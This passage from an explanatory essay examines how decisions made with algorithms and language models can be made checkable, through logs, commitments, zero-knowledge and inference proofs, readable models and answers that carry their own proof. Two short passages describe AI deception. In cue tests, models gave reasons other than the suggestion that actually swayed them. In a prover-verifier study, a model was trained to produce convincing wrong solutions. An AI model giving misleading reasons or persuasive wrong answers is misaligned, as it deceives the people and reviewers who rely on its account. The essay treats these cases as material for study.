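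Green accepts that better-designed checks might help, and suggests more research on asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Experiments have found that this can improve the final decision, though it takes more effort. The preliminary decision is also useful evidence for an auditor, who can look at whether a caseworker was justified in changing "approve" to "refuse" after seeing the advice. If the caseworker sees the advice first, the file shows only the refusal.

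An employer can also plant wrong recommendations in some cases and count how many the staff catch. A person who catches 12 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81%, so the employer needs to use more cases or pool results across staff. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real ones, because someone who always notices a missing signature may still accept a plausible misreading of a study plan.

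Neither measure will achieve much if staff do not have time to disagree with the model. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Suppose agreeing takes a caseworker 2 minutes, overriding takes 20, and the target is an average of 4 minutes a case. For 100 cases, the caseworker has 400 minutes, enough for at most 11 overrides. If the model is wrong in 15 of those cases, even a caseworker who spots every error must either miss the target or leave four uncorrected.

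## Records and proofs that make a justification checkable

A caseworker with four minutes cannot investigate how a model reached its recommendation, but the organisation that runs the model can prepare the evidence in advance. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that reviewers often cannot verify software unless its designers planned for review. For example, publishing the source code afterwards does not prove that the organisation used that code for a particular decision.

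### Keeping enough to repeat a decision

For the refused loan, the lender would need to keep the applicant's file, the points table and the pass mark as they stood on the day of the decision, along with the comparison group behind the reason code and the result. An examiner could then check the facts, add up the points again and test the stated reason. The examiner could also check consistency if the lender kept the records of other applicants. Storing these records costs the lender very little.

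Using a language model requires a longer record. It includes the whole prompt with any standing instructions, every document the model fetched, the exact model version, the temperature setting, the random seed (the number the software uses to generate its random choices), the output and any changes staff made to it. A lender that rents a model from another company may be unable to keep a copy of it, and the provider may withdraw that version before a dispute reaches court.

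Even with a complete record, a rerun may give a different answer because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracting the large number gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a language model's results can change with the order of such operations and with how many requests the server processes together. If rounding changes one token, every later token may change too.

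A reviewer can allow for small differences between hardware by comparing the model's internal values approximately. *TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante, 2025) compresses those values into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token decision. A reviewer who has the model can run it on the recorded text and check that the values are close enough, even on different hardware. This takes less time than generating the text did. A match is good evidence of which model processed the text, but not of whether its reasons were sound.

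A recorded seed does not show whether a draft was picked from several runs. Suppose an arbitrator in the leaking-roof dispute prefers the builder, although 60% of the model's drafts favour the owner. With three runs, there is a 78% chance that at least one draft favours the builder (1 − 0.6³). The arbitrator could keep that draft and its seed, and a reviewer could reproduce it. The log must therefore include every run, or someone else must help choose the seed beforehand. Kroll and colleagues likewise want random choices to bind whoever operates the system, so that nobody can rerun it until they get the result they want.

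Logs are also ordinary files, and Kroll and colleagues point out that people can rewrite them to describe events that never happened. Organisations therefore often send important logs to a separate system with restricted access.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, mainly to help companies and regulators spot risks, notice substantial changes to a system and monitor its use. Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a lender to keep everything an examiner would need to rerun a credit score decision.

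Under the EU's AI Act, companies must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. An applicant who disputes a job rejection after seven months may find that the logs have been deleted. The EU has postponed the Act's logging duties, along with other duties for high-risk systems, until at least December 2027. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the records of consumer credit applications for 25 months.

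### Fixing the rule before anyone applies

A lender can prove that it did not change its rule after seeing an application by using a cryptographic commitment, a published fingerprint that fixes a file without revealing it. For the points table, this would work as follows:

1. The lender puts the table, the pass mark and a long random number in one file.
2. A standard program called a hash function turns the file into a short string, which the lender publishes.
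3. The lender starts deciding applications.
4. If someone sues, the lender gives the file to the court, which runs the same program and compares the strings.

Nobody can feasibly find a different table with the same fingerprint. If the lender raised the pass mark from 150 to 160 after seeing the borrower's file, the fingerprints would not match.

The secret random number in the file prevents anyone from finding the table by guessing. Suppose everyone knows that each factor is worth a multiple of 10 from 10 to 100 points, and that the pass mark is a multiple of 10 from 10 to 300. There are only 30,000 such tables, and without the random number, a laptop could fingerprint them all almost instantly and find the one that matches.

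A commitment takes almost no effort to make, but it proves only that the table existed when the lender published the fingerprint. To confirm the refusal, the court still has to apply the table to the borrower's file, which it can do confidentially. Every applicant also has to see the same fingerprint, which a dated public register would ensure. Otherwise, a lender could commit to one table for some people and a harsher one for others.

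### Proving a refusal without showing the table

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender avoid showing the table even to the court. In the loan example, the lender would prove that it has a table that matches the published fingerprint and gives a refusal when applied to this applicant's file. The applicant's software checks the proof, which reveals nothing else about the table.

To make the proof, software turns each step of the calculation into an equation, including the steps that produce the 30 points for debt and the total of 140. The lender commits to all the values in these equations. In many modern systems, the software combines the equations into a polynomial identity, which the checker tests at random points instead of reading the values one by one. If any step is false, the two sides of the identity are different polynomials, and different polynomials can agree at only a few points.

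For a polynomial of degree one million and 2^124 possible test points, the chance of missing a false identity is at most 10^6/2^124, which is less than one in 10^31. The lender mixes in more random numbers so that the tested values reveal nothing about the table.

The statement can cover the reason as well as the refusal. The lender could commit to the average points of all applicants on each factor and prove that this borrower fell furthest below average on debt. The borrower would then know that the stated reason, "level of debt", came from the declared method. Together with the commitment, such proofs can also show that the lender used the same table for everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity.

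The proof does not show whether the file was accurate. If the credit bureau overstated the borrower's debt, the lender could validly prove a total of 140 when the true total was 150. A digital signature from the bureau would prove only that the bureau supplied the figure. A lender could also produce valid proofs from a table that openly gave men extra points, so the law still has to specify which rules a lender may commit to.

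### FairProof and ExpProof

Researchers have built proofs of two claims that matter to a refused borrower: that the decision did not depend on a sensitive factor, and that the lender computed its explanation honestly.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, address the claim about sensitive factors. Their system gives each applicant a number, ε, and a proof that it is a valid lower bound. Let x* be the applicant and x any other profile. Leaving out sensitive factors when measuring distance, the guarantee is:

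if the distance from x to x* is at most ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

The model must give the same decision whatever the person's sex, for example, as long as the other factors stay within ε of the applicant's. On data about German loan applicants, generating a certificate and its proof took 1.17 minutes on average, and the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. The networks had only two hidden layers, each with two to eight neurons. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models.

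The value of ε is also easy to misread. Because the lender's points table ignores sex, an applicant's ε would be the distance to the nearest approved profile. That is about 11.5 points for the refused borrower, but only about 0.6 for someone refused with 159 points. A small ε may therefore mean only that the applicant was close to the pass mark, and a large ε does not rule out a proxy, such as a postcode, that the lender left off the list of sensitive factors.

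*FairZK* (2025) scales much further by proving a bound on the fairness of the whole model. The proof uses the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, not a specific dataset. Generating it for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. A regulator might find this more useful than thousands of individual certificates, but a bound on overall fairness does not explain why a particular borrower was refused.

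*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines a commitment to the model with a proof that the company correctly ran LIME, the method that generates the explanation. Because LIME's result depends on which altered copies of the applicant's file it uses, a company could try different sets until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, the company first commits to a random number, and the applicant then supplies another. The sum of the two numbers determines the copies, so neither side can control the selection alone.

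The neural networks in these tests had two layers of 16 neurons. With 300 altered copies of each file, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Generating a proof took 4.85 minutes for a version of LIME that first searches for the boundary between approval and refusal. Converting the networks to the fixed-point numbers that the proof software requires reduced accuracy by about 1%.

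ExpProof prevents a company from deciding with one model and explaining another, or from secretly changing the settings for a particular applicant. But a company could still train the model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations, and Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof of the training too. The proof also doesn't make LIME's explanations informative. In the 2023 credit evaluation, LIME barely beat randomly chosen inputs on complex models, and a proof would have confirmed that those poor explanations were correctly computed.

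### Proofs for large language models

By November 2026, researchers could prove the calculations of much larger models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic built with university researchers and the company StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and later proves that this model produced a given reply. Solberg's Sable does the same for smaller models and longer texts.

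| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | About 32 billion parameters | About 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 44 tokens a second for a 4,096-token text | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
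| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The speeds come from different processors, so they are not directly comparable. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is modest for a visa refusal or an arbitral award. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve has an overhead of about 72 to 94 times the processor time of a standard service. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious obstacle, since the court files in the Los Angeles trial averaged 55 pages.

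Both systems' proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, while commercial services normally use rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored replies from an ordinary service matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. The proof also assumes that the model makes no random choices, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). An agency that wanted exact proofs would have to make its decisions with the provable version from the start.

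Faster methods check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to all the intermediate values and then reveal those along a few paths through the network. On a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation. A provider that cheats on a small part of the calculation may go undetected in any single check, so the method is better suited to repeated audits than to one person's appeal.

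*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses random checks to cover ordinary services without switching to whole numbers. At the default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in a reply and still pass. That is far too loose for an official decision, in which one token can turn an approval into a refusal, though it may be tolerable for a customer checking whether a cheaper model wrote a report. The paper also does not cover whether documents from outside tools are true.

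Even an exact proof shows only that a particular model wrote particular reasons from a particular prompt. In the cue tests, models followed a professor's suggestion and then often gave other reasons for their answers. Those misleading replies could all have come with valid proofs, because the models did generate them.

### Models simple enough to read

Some of these records and proofs are unnecessary if the lender uses a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model. If the model is readable, the reviewer can apply its actual rule.

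Rudin's best-known example is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it treats men aged 18 to 20 more harshly than women of the same age, and can argue about whether that is lawful.

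There is good evidence that readable models often lose little accuracy on data of this kind. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a readable model predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as a much more complex one.

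The readable pneumonia model also exposed a dangerous pattern. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and many had survived. Doctors who relied on that prediction might have sent such patients home. A complex model trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

These results do not extend to every task. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables of meaningful facts, such as debts and previous convictions. No short list of rules can be used to interpret a study plan or summarise an engineer's report as well as a language model can. Small losses of accuracy also add up for a large lender, since a readable model that is half a percentage point less accurate makes 5,000 more mistakes on a million applications.

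Being able to read a model doesn't always help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple formula were better at predicting the model's output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A court with time to study one formula is better able to find such mistakes than a caseworker who sees it beside every file.

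Lenders object that applicants can easily game a readable model and competitors can easily copy it. They could keep the model secret from the public, show it to a regulator and use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it has not changed. The proofs also require much less computation for a points table than for a neural network.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

A decision-maker that must use a language model can still require answers in a form that someone else can check. The Los Angeles software did this by quoting the court file. Checking a quotation takes almost no effort and shows whether a cited fact matches the record, but not whether the model left out a passage that supported the opposite conclusion.

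Fixed rules allow a fuller check. If programmers write the lender's table as code, a language model only has to extract the applicant's figures, and ordinary software can do the sum and compare it with 160. The reviewer then checks the extracted figures against the file and the code against the rule. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed a programming language for this purpose, Catala, and found an error in the official software for French family benefits when they used Catala to write out the rules.

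Researchers have also trained models to prove their answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) had a small model find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60, the answer is 12. The model can prove this by also giving the equation 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. The checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 12, so no larger common divisor exists.

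With the best training method, the model gave a correct answer and a valid proof for 96% of test pairs. The checker rejected the rest. Since this checker can't accept a wrong answer, nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the answer.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied a looser version of the idea to school mathematics. They trained a large model to write solutions that convinced a smaller one, rewarding it for correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others, while the small model learned to tell them apart. After this training, people with little time were better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. A convincing wrong solution can fool a small model or a hurried person, but not the arithmetic checker.

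*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines how human checkers differ from those in the classical theory of interactive proofs. In that theory, a powerful prover answers a weaker checker's questions. The theory assumes that the checker carries out every step exactly. If each round has an independent 50% chance of exposing a false claim, the chance that 20 rounds all miss it is less than one in a million. But a person who misunderstands a legal term may overlook the same error in all 20 rounds.

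Judgments such as "reasonable" or "credible" are even harder to check, because nobody can write an exact test for the right answer. Software can confirm that a landlord gave 12 days' notice, but not that 12 days was reasonable for a family with a sick child. A legislature could make the decision checkable by defining reasonable notice as 14 days, but that would remove the discretion that the word "reasonable" was meant to leave.

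Training has the same problem. Kirchner and colleagues could reward correct solutions because they knew the answers to the mathematics problems. There is no answer key for whether a witness was credible, and a model rewarded for convincing a checker without one may learn only to persuade. In the leaking-roof dispute, software could prove that $40,000 minus $15,000 is $25,000 and confirm every quotation from the engineer's report, but the arbitrator would still have to decide whether to believe the engineer or the builder's photographs.
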